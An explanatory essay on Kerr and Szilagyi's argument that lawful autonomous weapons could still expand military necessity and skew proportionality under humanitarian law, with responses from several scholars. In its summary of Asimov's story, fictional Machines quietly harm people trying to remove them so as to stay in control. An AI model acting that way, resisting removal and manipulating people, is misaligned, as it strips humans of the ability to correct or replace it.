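# Kerr and Szilagyi's "Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies?" on robotic warfare and the laws of war

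## What is the article, and what must a reader know to follow it?

In *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies?* (2018), the Canadian legal scholars Ian Kerr and Katie Szilagyi argue that robots that select and attack people on their own could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how armies fight, and still make war more destructive. They reason that a new weapon leads commanders to see more as necessary, which distorts the legal test that limits harm to civilians.

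Kerr and Szilagyi call these machines lethal autonomous robots. Their objection to them would hold even if software could tell a soldier from a farmer without error. A common objection is that software cannot do this reliably, but that objection weakens as the software improves. The title plays on Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" ("evitable" means avoidable). This account of the argument is based on the article's abstract and on Kerr and Szilagyi's other writings, chiefly a companion chapter from 2016.

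### The authors

Kerr joined the University of Ottawa's law faculty in 2000 and held the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology from 2001, with appointments in law, medicine, philosophy and information studies. According to the university's notice of his death in August 2019, he also urged governments at the United Nations to ban such weapons worldwide and persuaded leading computer scientists to support the ban.

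Weapons were a small part of Kerr's work. The biography in the Ian R. Kerr Archive's *Press Kit* gives his two research themes as privacy and surveillance, and the merging of humans with machines. Two other pieces, which Kerr summarized for general readers in *Book Chapters*, give context for the article. One is a 2013 chapter on predictive technologies. Kerr feared that people would treat the apparent efficiency of prediction as a reason to move the law away from punishing acts after the fact and toward preventing them in advance. The weapons article makes much the same argument, that when a machine makes something possible, the legal standard shifts to allow it.

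In the other piece, by contrast, Kerr and Jason Millar argued that people should sometimes give decision-making authority to "expert robots" that consistently outperform humans, even when the human disagrees. So Kerr had no general objection to letting machines decide. Applied to war, their reasoning would seem to favor a robot that follows the law better than soldiers do. An opponent of such weapons who accepts this reasoning needs an objection that applies even if the robot does its job well, such as the argument about necessity.

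Before studying law, Szilagyi earned a degree in biosystems engineering from the University of Manitoba in 2008. According to the University of Ottawa's notice *Katie Szilagyi*, she began working with Kerr as a first-year law student, on subjects that included autonomous weapons. She finished her law degree in 2012, with specializations in technology law and international law, and later clerked at Canada's Federal Court of Appeal and practiced commercial litigation. She is now an associate professor at the University of Manitoba. In her 2022 doctoral thesis, she argued that artificial intelligence makes the rule of law vulnerable by moving power from legal decision-makers to machines.

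### Publication history

*Law, Culture and the Humanities* printed Kerr and Szilagyi's article in February 2018 (volume 14, issue 1, pages 45 to 82), but it probably went online around November 2013 or not long after. Its DOI, the publisher's permanent identifier for the article, dates from 2013. The introduction to the same group of articles has a 2013 copyright line, and a law-and-literature blog announced it on November 7 of that year in a post titled *International Law and Science Fiction* (2013).

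Diplomacy on autonomous weapons had barely started in those years. States first agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. That first mandate covered only an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group later took over the work. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's sessions in 2024, 2025 and 2026 ended with members adopting a final report by consensus.

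In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. They agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons, but not to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a ban, and the United States was among those opposed. Kerr and Szilagyi wrote before almost all of this, so their argument is not a comment on any draft treaty text.

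### The symposium on science fiction

Kerr and Szilagyi's article on the laws of war appeared in a humanities journal as part of a symposium on international law and science fiction, which the Israeli legal scholars Orna Ben-Naftali and Zvi Triger introduced. Ben-Naftali and Triger (2018) observed in *The Human Conditioning* that international lawyers had paid little attention to what new technologies do to human rights, humanitarian concerns and the idea of being human. They listed the usual explanations: fear of technology, ignorance of it, the habit of treating it as a mere instrument, and a feeling that such questions belong to novelists.

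Ben-Naftali and Triger asked lawyers to pursue that last explanation. If science fiction has examined the relation between people and machines for decades, lawyers can learn from it. They placed the request within the "law and literature" movement, whose members read literary works for what they can teach about law. They tested the idea on technologies that create or save life (cloning and organ donation) and on one that ends it (the lethal autonomous robot).

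The next article in the issue, Shai Lavi's *Cloning international law* (2018), reads Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* alongside a United Nations declaration on human cloning and a European court's limits on stem-cell patents. Its subject and position suggest that it is also part of the symposium. According to their abstract, Kerr and Szilagyi were assigned to examine "the blurry lines between science and fiction" in policy discussions about military robots. That task is narrower than the one in the introduction and more open to the possibility that fiction has already influenced policy.

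### The companion chapter

Kerr and Szilagyi returned to the subject in *Asleep at the Switch?* (2016), a chapter of *Robot Law*, a collection that Kerr edited with Ryan Calo and Michael Froomkin. The chapter's core claim, like the article's, is that when a disruptive technology changes what is possible, more things come to look necessary, and the robot becomes a "force multiplier of military necessity". In military usage, a force multiplier is anything that lets the same force achieve more, such as good radios or night-vision equipment. Kerr and Szilagyi apply the phrase to the legal justification for using force.

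In both works, Kerr and Szilagyi also criticize technological neutrality, the view that the same legal rules can govern any technology without the technology changing them. In the chapter, they warn that neutrality "is not a safe presumption". In the article, they go a little further and link it to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt to it. They contend that international humanitarian law is presented as neutral but leaves room for deterministic thinking once an army has adopted a weapon.

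The chapter and the article differ mostly in what surrounds this core. In the chapter, Kerr and Szilagyi surveyed the state of robotic warfare and its military advantages, and set out to show that nobody has to adopt the weapons. They also predicted "serious and catastrophic consequences" if robots get full autonomy to fire in complicated, context-dependent situations. That is partly a worry about robots making mistakes. In the article's abstract, they set mistakes aside and suppose that the robots do comply with IHL. The chapter's abstract does not mention science fiction, which gives the article its subtitle and its place in the symposium.

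Someone who has read only the chapter could therefore think Kerr and Szilagyi's argument is that killer robots are dangerous because they are unreliable. The article's thesis is more unusual and harder to answer with better engineering.

### Three principles and one attack

The thesis concerns three principles of IHL, which one example can illustrate. Suppose an enemy ammunition truck is parked overnight beside a bakery, and a commander is considering destroying the truck with a missile.

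Distinction, which Kerr and Szilagyi call discrimination, is the rule that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Its main treaty source is Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The truck is a military objective because it contributes to the enemy's fighting. The bakery is not, so the commander may not aim at it, for example to frighten the town. The rule also covers the choice of weapon. Article 51 of the protocol prohibits means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" (quoted in Lundgren and Wood, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Firing a volley of unguided rockets across the whole district would break this rule even though the truck is a lawful target.

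Proportionality limits the civilian harm an attack may cause even when it is properly aimed at a military target. Suppose the commander expects the explosion to kill four people on the bakery's night shift. Under Article 51, the attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If the truck is carrying shells for an assault at dawn, the advantage is large, and many military lawyers would probably approve the strike. If it is carrying a few boxes of rifle rounds for a unit that has already withdrawn, four deaths look plainly excessive. The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against advantage. Both are forecasts, so the test is what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not what happened.

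Military necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires and that the law does not otherwise forbid. No single article of the protocol gives a general definition. A classic statement is in the Lieber Code, the instructions that the Union army issued in 1863 during the American Civil War. It limited necessity to lawful measures that are indispensable for securing the ends of the war. If the commander's own troops have already taken the street and the truck's crew has surrendered, the missile serves no military purpose, so necessity does not justify firing it. Necessity also cannot justify an attack that violates distinction or proportionality.

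The principles leave different amounts of room for judgment. Whether the vehicle is an ammunition truck is mostly a question of fact, but the value of destroying it, and whether the war effort needs it destroyed tonight, depend on what the commander is trying to do and what other means are available. Kerr and Szilagyi argue that a new weapon influences the law through these judgments.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

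When Kerr and Szilagyi wrote, "lethal autonomous robot" was a common term. The current, broader term is "autonomous weapon", which means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A missile is autonomous in this sense if an officer launches it toward a town with instructions to find and hit any military vehicle, but not if the officer picks out a truck and guides the missile to it.

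The United States Department of Defense uses almost this wording. The United Nations expert group provisionally agreed on a similar definition in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. The group added that a system still fits the definition if a person set the target's parameters in advance, so the missile searching for military vehicles would qualify.

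Beyond that, Lundgren and Wood write, there is "still no broadly agreed view" after more than a decade of talks. They object mainly that the usual definition is too broad. It covers landmines, missile interceptors and radar-homing missiles, some of which armies have had for decades, and arguably even a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. Other definitions are too narrow. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", a bar so high that the ministry could say it had no such weapons and planned none.

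Lundgren and Wood also object to the expert group's 2026 wording, which covers only systems able to attack in a way that results in loss of life. A system built to shoot down missiles can kill people when the debris falls on a town. They propose a broad base definition, to which lawyers or engineers can add the terms they need for a particular purpose.

This dispute affects which weapons the article's argument covers. Kerr and Szilagyi describe machines that "might one day" kill without human oversight, so they evidently had something newer than a landmine in mind. The mechanism they describe also starts with a technology that changes what an army can do. On the broadest definition, some autonomous weapons made that change generations ago, so the argument should apply to them too, unless someone can explain why it does not.

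### The project the authors answer

Kerr and Szilagyi wrote in response to projects to build military robots that comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). The best known is that of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who described it in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin started from the war crimes that human soldiers commit out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. A robot has none of these feelings and no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in a doubtful case where a frightened soldier would shoot.

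The proposal's main technical component, which Arkin named the ethical governor, sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the part that carries it out. Programmers write the prohibitions of IHL and the mission's rules of engagement into the governor as formal constraints, and the governor blocks any proposal to fire that violates one of them. In the example of the truck and the bakery, the robot would have to establish that the truck is a military vehicle, estimate the harm to the people inside the bakery, and look for a weapon or firing position that reduces that harm. It would not fire if no acceptable option remained.

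Many critics doubt that programmers can turn a judgment like proportionality into constraints of this kind. Kerr and Szilagyi argue in their abstract that "even if lethal autonomous robots comport with IHL", adopting them will expand what armies regard as necessary, so their thesis does not depend on that doubt.

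## How could a lawful robot make war more destructive?

Kerr and Szilagyi argue that new weapons can change what IHL permits in practice, even though people present it as neutral between technologies. Once a new weapon lets an army do something, its commanders may come to see doing it as necessary. That affects proportionality, because the more an attack seems to matter, the more civilian deaths it seems to justify. The army ends up using more destructive force, and its lawyers approve that force under unchanged rules. Kerr and Szilagyi call this "skewing the proportionality metric".

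The truck beside the bakery illustrates the steps. Suppose the army has only a few aircraft, and dozens of enemy trucks drive to the front every night. The commander lets most of them pass, and nobody thinks the war depends on stopping one that carries a few boxes of rifle rounds. Then the army buys a fleet of robots that can watch every road and strike on their own. Staff officers begin to plan offensives assuming that no supplies get through. A truck that gets past the robots now threatens the plan, so destroying it looks necessary. The same four people work the bakery's night shift, but the military advantage that the commander weighs against their lives seems larger than before.

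Many military lawyers see the relation between law and technology differently from Kerr and Szilagyi. In *Out of the Loop*, a defense of autonomous weapons, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, hold that the rules of war apply in full to weapons invented after states wrote the rules. They quote the Red Cross: "new technologies do not change existing law, but rather must abide by it." Kerr and Szilagyi can accept that the rules apply, but they dispute that the rules go on permitting the same amount of force, since commanders judge "military advantage" in light of the weapons they have.

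### More strikes under the same rules

Part of the argument holds even if nobody's standards change. In an invented example, with figures that are not Kerr and Szilagyi's, an army carries out ten lawful strikes a day, each with two expected civilian deaths, for a total of 20. It then adopts robots and carries out a hundred lawful strikes a day, each with one expected civilian death. The expected deaths per strike have halved, but the daily total has risen to 100. To keep the total at 20, the robots would have to cut expected deaths to 0.2 per strike.

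The proportionality rule does not address this increase, because commanders apply it to one attack at a time, in what Schmitt and Thurnher call a "case-by-case" judgment. States must also review a new weapon's legality before using it, but Schmitt and Thurnher say these reviews generally leave out proportionality because it depends on the circumstances of each attack. An army could therefore pass the review and satisfy the proportionality rule in a hundred attacks a day without ever having to justify the total harm.

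Schmitt and Thurnher expect the United States to stop requiring a human decision for each lethal attack, for three reasons: it can take scores of people to operate one remotely piloted aircraft, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and human operators may be too slow for future combat. All three also limit how many strikes an army can make, so removing the operator should lead it to attack more often. However, an army might instead make the same number of strikes with fewer people, and it would eventually run out of targets.

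The daily totals also leave out how long the war lasts. If a hundred robot strikes a day end the war in 20 days, and ten strikes a day without robots would have ended it in 100, then 2,000 civilians die either way. If the robots end it in fewer than 20 days, they save lives. Defenders of the weapons can fairly make this argument, although an enemy with its own robots may not give in any sooner.

### Do the rules themselves loosen?

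Kerr and Szilagyi claim that the number of attacks would rise, and also that if the standard for judging a strike excessive shifts, commanders would accept some strikes they would once have rejected. The second claim is more original and harder to defend.

One objection is that military necessity is a restraint. The Lieber Code allows only indispensable measures, and buying a weapon does not make its use indispensable. Schmitt and Thurnher go further and argue that necessity is not a separate rule but a principle underlying the whole body of law, with "little or no independent valence" in judging autonomous weapons. Other rules, such as proportionality and the ban on attacking soldiers who have surrendered, already limit the use of force. If that is right, necessity is not a separate permission that robots could expand, and the effect Kerr and Szilagyi describe would have to come through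 the way commanders estimate military advantage.

The added destruction could well come through military necessity, since some definitions of it are much broader than Lieber's. In the *Hostage* case of 1948, a Nuremberg tribunal held that necessity permits a belligerent, subject to the laws of war, to use "any amount and kind of force" to make the enemy submit "with the least possible expenditure of time, life, and money". By that definition, a faster, cheaper weapon serves necessity better. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes the passage to explain why states are racing to build these weapons, which he thinks promise to be the "ideal instantiation" of military necessity. Heller expects the robots to obey IHL and disagrees with most of their critics, but his view of the link between capability and necessity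 is close to Kerr and Szilagyi's.

The duty of precaution is a more serious problem for Kerr and Szilagyi. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to minimize harm to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher consider this the key to the controversy. If a human-operated weapon would do the same job with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to the operator, the law forbids using the robot. The duty can also rule out older weapons. If the army has a robot available that can wreck the truck's engine without touching the bakery, the commander may no longer fire the missile, even though doing so was lawful last year. New technology has then tightened the standard, the reverse of what Kerr and Szilagyi predict.

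However, Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the duty has "a fair degree of elasticity", because so much depends on what is feasible. It also mostly governs how an army carries out an attack, or which of several similar targets it picks. It can reduce the deaths at the bakery, but it does not limit how many trucks the army attacks.

Kerr and Szilagyi can reply to the legal objections that they are writing about what people perceive as necessary, and that a definition in a legal code does not settle how commanders will judge a target in the middle of a war. But if a commander overrates a few boxes of rifle rounds and kills four bakers, the strike is unlawful, so it is no longer a case of a robot complying with IHL and doing damage anyway. Their argument holds only if the changed perception becomes the legal standard.

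The legal standard could plausibly loosen without any state agreeing to loosen it. As Schmitt and Thurnher explain, IHL has no accepted definition of "excessive", and the test is what a reasonable attacker would do in the circumstances. If most commanders come to believe that no truck can be allowed to get through, a reasonable commander will believe it too, and the test will permit more harm than it did before.

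Whether this happens is an empirical question that the reply leaves open. Someone would have to show that commanders see more as necessary after they get a new weapon, and that the weapon is the cause, since a war that is going badly could have the same effect. Expectations of care may rise at the same time, because an army that can see into every street has fewer excuses for hitting the wrong house.

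Software might make such a shift easier to detect. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that programmers could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. They think that valuing an enemy tank at one civilian would generally be reasonable in intense fighting, and that the robot could accept more harm if it found a concentration of tanks. A setting that is too lenient would affect every attack by every robot that uses it, rather than the single attack affected by a soldier's lenient judgment. But the setting is recorded as a number, so an inspector could compare it with last year's.

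Lawyers already disagree about whether preserving the attacking weapon counts as part of the military advantage, and Schmitt and Thurnher note that the dispute applies equally to autonomous weapons. If it does count, an army could accept more civilian deaths to protect an expensive robot. Schmitt and Thurnher would consider the protection of an army's own forces only when deciding which precautions are feasible, which they say is the more widely accepted view.

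### The case for the robots

Schmitt and Thurnher were responding to Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They argue that a ban could leave civilians worse off. A robot might have better sensors than any crewed system, or carry non-lethal weapons that crewed systems lack. If states banned the robot, an attacker could lawfully use a cruder crewed system, because the less harmful robot would no longer be available.

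Heller also describes at length how badly people make decisions in combat. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they tend to see what they expect to see. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion does not prevent these deaths, because the soldier has mistaken the civilian for a fighter.

This is a strong argument against the claim that robots would be worse than soldiers at following the law, but a much weaker one against Kerr and Szilagyi, who suppose that robots do follow the law. Suppose the 70% figure held for the invented army above, and its robots eliminated every such mistake. Deaths per strike would fall from 2 to 0.6. The daily total would still pass 20 once the army made more than 33 strikes a day, and at 100 strikes it would be 60.

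Heller himself considers one objection of this kind the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons. Voters in democracies turn against wars in which many of their own soldiers die. They also dislike killing foreign civilians, and he cites survey experiments in two Western countries in which support for military action fell as the civilian death toll rose. If robots reduce both kinds of death, governments will find it easier to go to war. Like Kerr and Szilagyi, Heller concludes that lawful robots could increase the total amount of violence, but his argument depends on the number of wars rather than on how commanders understand necessity.

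Then he points out that the objection applies to other weapons as well as robots. High-altitude bombing, drones and even sniper rifles also keep soldiers out of danger, and any weapon more precise than the one before it makes war easier to accept. The same point applies to Kerr and Szilagyi, because if new capabilities expand what armies see as necessary, guided bombs should have done so decades ago. They could accept this and say that robots are a bigger step, but they would then need to explain how much bigger.

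In a 2025 reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic accuse him of comparing real, flawed soldiers with an imaginary, perfect machine. Some of his evidence on machine vision came from companies selling the technology, including a promotional video for a product that detects hidden weapons in places like shopping malls. Schwarz and Renic want people to judge a weapon system by what it does in practice. They argue that designers currently build targeting systems for speed and volume. They cite a report that an operator using Project Maven, an American military AI program, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

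Much of this reply is about reliability, which Kerr and Szilagyi assume for the sake of argument. The point about speed and volume is more useful to them, because it would hold even if all 80 targets were lawful. But a person approved each of those targets. The figure is evidence that software can speed up targeting, and an army can use it that way without giving the final decision to a machine.

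### Necessity as an argument against killing

The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, argues that military necessity counts against these weapons. He grants the defenders' claims that the robot aims better than any soldier, thinks faster, and can take risks because nobody dies if it is destroyed. But he asks why such a robot would need to kill. An army wins by putting enemy fighters out of action, and a wound is usually enough to do that, so a robot that good could aim for the legs.

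Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Wood concludes that a robot designed to kill probably violates that rule if disabling the enemy works just as well. He does not object to non-lethal autonomous weapons, and he would let a robot ask a human for permission when killing seems unavoidable. He concedes that the argument from necessity fails if lethal robots turn out to fight substantially better, but says the state would have to demonstrate this before using them, because the protocol requires a legal review of new weapons.

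Kerr and Szilagyi agree with Wood that what is necessary depends on what is possible. But they argue that a more capable weapon leads commanders to see more force as necessary, while Wood argues that it makes killing less necessary, so the law should permit less of it. Wood's concern is to spare enemy fighters, while Kerr and Szilagyi are concerned with the proportionality rule, which protects civilians.

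Armies have resisted Wood's reading of the principle before, though he may well be right about what it ought to mean. In 2009 the Red Cross published guidance arguing that humanity and military necessity create a duty to use the least harmful means, even against lawful targets. According to Shany and Shereshevsky's *Programmed to Obey* (2025), key states and commentators largely rejected this duty. Critics answered that a fighter who wants to live can surrender. Wood would reply that he relies on the rules for weapons, which are stricter on this point than the rules for soldiers. Even so, governments that rejected such a duty for their troops seem unlikely to accept it for their robots.

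Shany and Shereshevsky also see a danger in basing new legal duties on broad principles. If humanitarian lawyers can read the principle of humanity broadly, military lawyers can do the same with necessity, for instance to justify attacking a militant group's financial assets or refusing to let in relief. This partly supports Kerr and Szilagyi's view that necessity is elastic, although here it expands through lawyers' arguments rather than through a new weapon.

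### The choice not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky's main argument is the closest to Kerr and Szilagyi's of any discussed here. They too assume that autonomous weapons could follow IHL at least as well as people do, and they object anyway. Their reason is that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, and soldiers sometimes hold their fire. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because he no longer saw a "Fascist", only a fellow creature.

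Shany and Shereshevsky fear that machines would bring a battlefield with "the full extent of permissible force, all the time, against all legitimate targets". They are concerned partly with human dignity, because they think it matters that a person being targeted can still hope for a different outcome. But they also warn that blindly applying international humanitarian law could lead to something near total war, even if armies attacked only legitimate targets. Their argument resembles Kerr and Szilagyi's, but they do not cite the earlier paper, so the resemblance is no evidence of influence.

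Shany and Shereshevsky treat the legal limit as fixed and expect machines to carry out every attack it permits, where people often hold back. Kerr and Szilagyi expect the limit itself to loosen. They could both be right, in which case the law would permit more attacks and machines would carry out all of them.

Heller thinks human restraint prevents very little violence. He cites figures from the Vietnam War suggesting that about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat, and notes that a crew dropping bombs from 25,000 feet never sees the people below. Mercy can also lead to deaths later. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers could have shot a German who was enjoying the spring weather, but they scared him off instead. Their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

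These are fair points about mercy at the moment of firing. They apply less to the ordinary reasons armies leave lawful targets alone, such as a shortage of crews or a target not worth the trouble. Those reasons probably prevent far more attacks than mercy does, and autonomous weapons would weaken them as well.

Shany and Shereshevsky allow that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection. They also accept that engineers might one day build machines that hold back as people do, though they see few signs that states plan to. More simply, an army could cap the number of strikes its robots make in a day. That would deal with the hundred lawful strikes while the cap lasted. But the army's commanders would set the cap and, if Kerr and Szilagyi are right, would come to see a higher one as necessary.

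## Are robot weapons inevitable, and do stories make them seem so?

Isaac Asimov set "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) in 2052, when four supercomputers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four regions. The Machines have begun to make small mistakes. Stephen Byerley, head of the world government, finds that the mistakes have hurt people connected to the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines. He suspects its members of causing the mistakes by disobeying the Machines' instructions. The robot expert Susan Calvin thinks the Machines are making the mistakes on purpose. Their programming forbids them to let humanity come to harm, and they have calculated that humanity is safest if they stay in charge, so they do a little damage to the people who want to remove them.

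Byerley is horrified. Calvin answers that people never controlled their own future, because economic and natural forces always did, and that the Machines have at least made war unnecessary. Near the end she tells Byerley that all conflicts are now evitable and only the Machines are inevitable. Kerr and Szilagyi's title turns her remark into a question.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, had borrowed the word before them in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), where he calls for a ban on robots that choose human targets and includes a note on the allusion to Asimov. Asimov's story, which contains no robot weapons, is about people who hand over important decisions to machines because the machines make them well, and who then cannot take those decisions back.

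### Kerr's editorials

Kerr feared something similar from robot weapons. In *Keep Killer Robots Fictional* (2014), an editorial for the *Ottawa Citizen*, Kerr wrote that the concern is "not a robot uprising" and that the real danger is people voluntarily giving up control and becoming dependent on the machines. (Kerr's website says the newspaper ran the piece on April 26, 2016. But the site's own copy is dated April 27, 2014, and describes the 2016 book *Robot Law* as forthcoming, so 2014 must be right.)

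Kerr traced the hope behind these weapons to Aristotle, who imagined that automatons could take over undesirable work and make slaves unnecessary. Asimov made the hope respectable by adding that programmers could build obedience into every robot, so people would trust robots and stop fearing they would turn on their makers. Advocates of robot soldiers similarly say that programmers can write the laws of war into a weapon. Kerr objected that such programming does nothing to justify handing life-and-death decisions to "relatively limited software algorithms".

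That is a partial reading of Asimov, many of whose stories are about robots that cause trouble by following their rules. In "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines take over because of the rule against harming people. The story illustrates Kerr's fear much better than it does the comforting view of robots that the editorial attributes to Asimov.

The editorial also explains how Kerr could oppose robot weapons after arguing with Jason Millar that people should sometimes defer to expert robots. Whether to let a car drive itself may depend only on evidence about safety. For weapons, Kerr wanted someone to establish that a robot can make the judgments that distinction, proportionality and military necessity require. Kerr thought robots were far from able to do this and would remain unable to for the foreseeable future.

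But these are also questions of evidence, so they make a weapon harder to justify than a car but don't make it a different kind of case. Any difference in kind has to come from Kerr's further claim that letting a robot make a life-or-death decision "crosses a fundamental moral line" even if the robot obeys the law. Kerr also said that such robots would make it easier to go to war, and summarized the argument about necessity in one sentence.

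The editorial appeared two days before Canadian campaigners launched their effort to ban these weapons. Kerr asked the Canadian government for four things:

- a national moratorium on the use of killer robots;
- a commitment to obey IHL and human rights law in all work on robot weapons, and to strengthen that law if necessary;
- as much openness as possible about its internal weapons reviews, including the measures it uses to test robots;
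- participation in the international debate, and readiness to exchange best practices with other states.

The campaign wanted a ban on developing, producing and using the weapons, which is much more than a moratorium on use. The request about test measures seems the most useful against the problem Kerr and Szilagyi describe, because it would let outsiders check whether an army's standards had loosened.

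By July 2015 Kerr was arguing for a full ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Kerr had signed an open letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for one, and defended it in a second editorial. As Kerr summarized the argument, efficacy alone can never justify "playing Russian roulette with the lives of others". But soldiers with ordinary missiles also gamble with civilians' lives, so this argument too depends on the claim that leaving the gamble to a machine is especially wrong.

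### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call robot weapons inevitable may mean that somebody will build them, that states cannot avoid using them, or that the law must therefore adapt to them. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

There is a strong case that somebody will build robot weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher's reasons for removing the human operator (staffing, jamming and speed) all support it, and militaries have already acted on the need for speed. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes a system on armored vehicles that can detect an incoming rocket-propelled grenade and shoot it down before the crew knows about it. American warships with the Aegis combat system have a mode that does the same to incoming missiles.

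Radio links have other problems besides jamming. Remotely piloted drones send large amounts of data through satellites, which limits how many an army can fly at once. A submarine has to stay silent to stay hidden, so nobody can steer an unmanned one by constant radio contact.

These pressures are real but strongest in particular settings. A navy can let a computer shoot down missiles, and perhaps let an unmanned submarine hunt warships, without letting a robot decide which people to shoot in a town. Military advantage explains why governments want a weapon but doesn't show that they are unable to go without it.

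The argument from gradual automation comes closer to showing that. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who opposed a ban, expected autonomous weapons to arrive in small steps. An army might first buy a drone that flies itself to an area, then one that follows a vehicle, then one that suggests targets, then one that fires unless the operator objects. Each purchase looks like a modest improvement on the last, and the government never makes a separate decision to adopt autonomous weapons.

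Sharkey pointed out that a self-driving or self-flying robot is not a weapon until someone arms it, so a weapons treaty may not cover it, and arming it can be simple once the rest works. The Predator drone was unarmed until the United States put weapons on it in February 2001. Sharkey concluded that states should agree on a ban early, since it could be too late once a finished weapon exists. Gradual automation makes it hard to refrain from developing robot weapons, but it is also a reason to set limits while that is still fairly easy.

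Sharkey asked what would stop an enemy in danger of losing from copying an army that had gained a large advantage from these robots. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to rule definitively on whether a state could use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. Sharkey expected states to use robots in much less desperate circumstances, and warned that without an explicit ban "military necessity will dictate that they are used, ready or not". That prediction applies to states with no agreement between them. A treaty that rivals believed in would reduce the competitive pressure, although compliance would be hard to check when the difference between a permitted drone and a forbidden one may be a software update.

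In 1995, states banned blinding laser weapons before the weapons had come into wide use, under the same convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence that an early ban can work, because armies had much less to gain from blinding lasers than they have from autonomous weapons.

Even if states do build and use autonomous weapons, it does not follow that the law must adapt to them. The Syrian government used chemical weapons in its civil war, and other states did not respond by making them legal. A defender of autonomous weapons can fairly answer that a looser rule that armies follow might save more civilians than a ban they ignore. But that is an argument about which rule would work best, and it needs evidence about how armies behave. Kerr and Szilagyi's objection to technological determinism applies to people who skip that argument and assume that a weapon's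 arrival settles what the law should say.

### Robots that sound like people

Sharkey blamed some of the confusion on science fiction and journalism, but thought the way military researchers describe their own machines was more dangerous. He mainly criticized Ronald Arkin, whose ethical governor is meant to stop a robot from firing unlawfully. Arkin also programmed a sense of guilt into the robot, as a single number that rises each time a person reports an ethical violation. When the number passes a set limit, the robot stops firing.

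Sharkey compared Arkin's "guilt" variable to a thermostat, which turns off the heating at a set temperature. Nobody would call a thermostat ethical because a court made the owner of a care home install it to keep the residents warm. If Arkin had called the variable a "weapons disabler", readers would have understood what it does. "Guilt" suggests that the robot knows it has responsibilities and can regret failing in them. Sharkey called such words "linguistic Trojan horses" because readers who accept them also attribute to the program human qualities it does not have.

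He borrowed the underlying point from Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist who had criticized AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped the programs would do. A researcher who labels a routine "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone else was still convinced that it understood.

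People make this mistake even when a robot looks nothing like a person. Sharkey describes a 1990s test in Arizona in which a many-legged robot cleared mines by stamping on them, losing a leg each time. A US colonel stopped the test because he found it inhumane. Soldiers have taken bomb-disposal robots fishing and put rods in the robots' grippers.

Sharkey shows that calling a robot "more humane than a soldier" is misleading, but not that the robot would kill more civilians than a soldier would. A weapons disabler that reliably prevented unlawful attacks would be worth having whatever it was called, so Sharkey needed separate arguments that it would be unreliable. His doubts about whether robots could recognize civilians date from 2012, and machine vision has improved enormously since then. His point about language has held up better. It also helps explain why delegation can look harmless,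 since people will more readily hand a decision to a robot they think has a conscience.

### Do stories change what people think?

Kerr worried about stories that make robots seem safe, but far more of the public debate draws on frightening ones, especially the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer system starts a nuclear war and sends humanlike machines to kill the survivors. Teresa Heffernan, a literature professor in Halifax, criticizes the use of such stories in a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Journalists write that the weapons have "jumped from the pages of science fiction to reality", and Pentagon officials have talked about a "Terminator conundrum". Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to the Terminators" and those machines make faster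 decisions, even bad ones.

Heffernan thinks such talk makes the weapons seem to develop on their own, when companies are selling them and governments are buying them. She cites an estimate that the global market for military AI reached $8.58 billion in 2023. She is just as critical of the open letter that Kerr signed, because many of its signatories had made their fortunes in an AI industry that developed with military funding.

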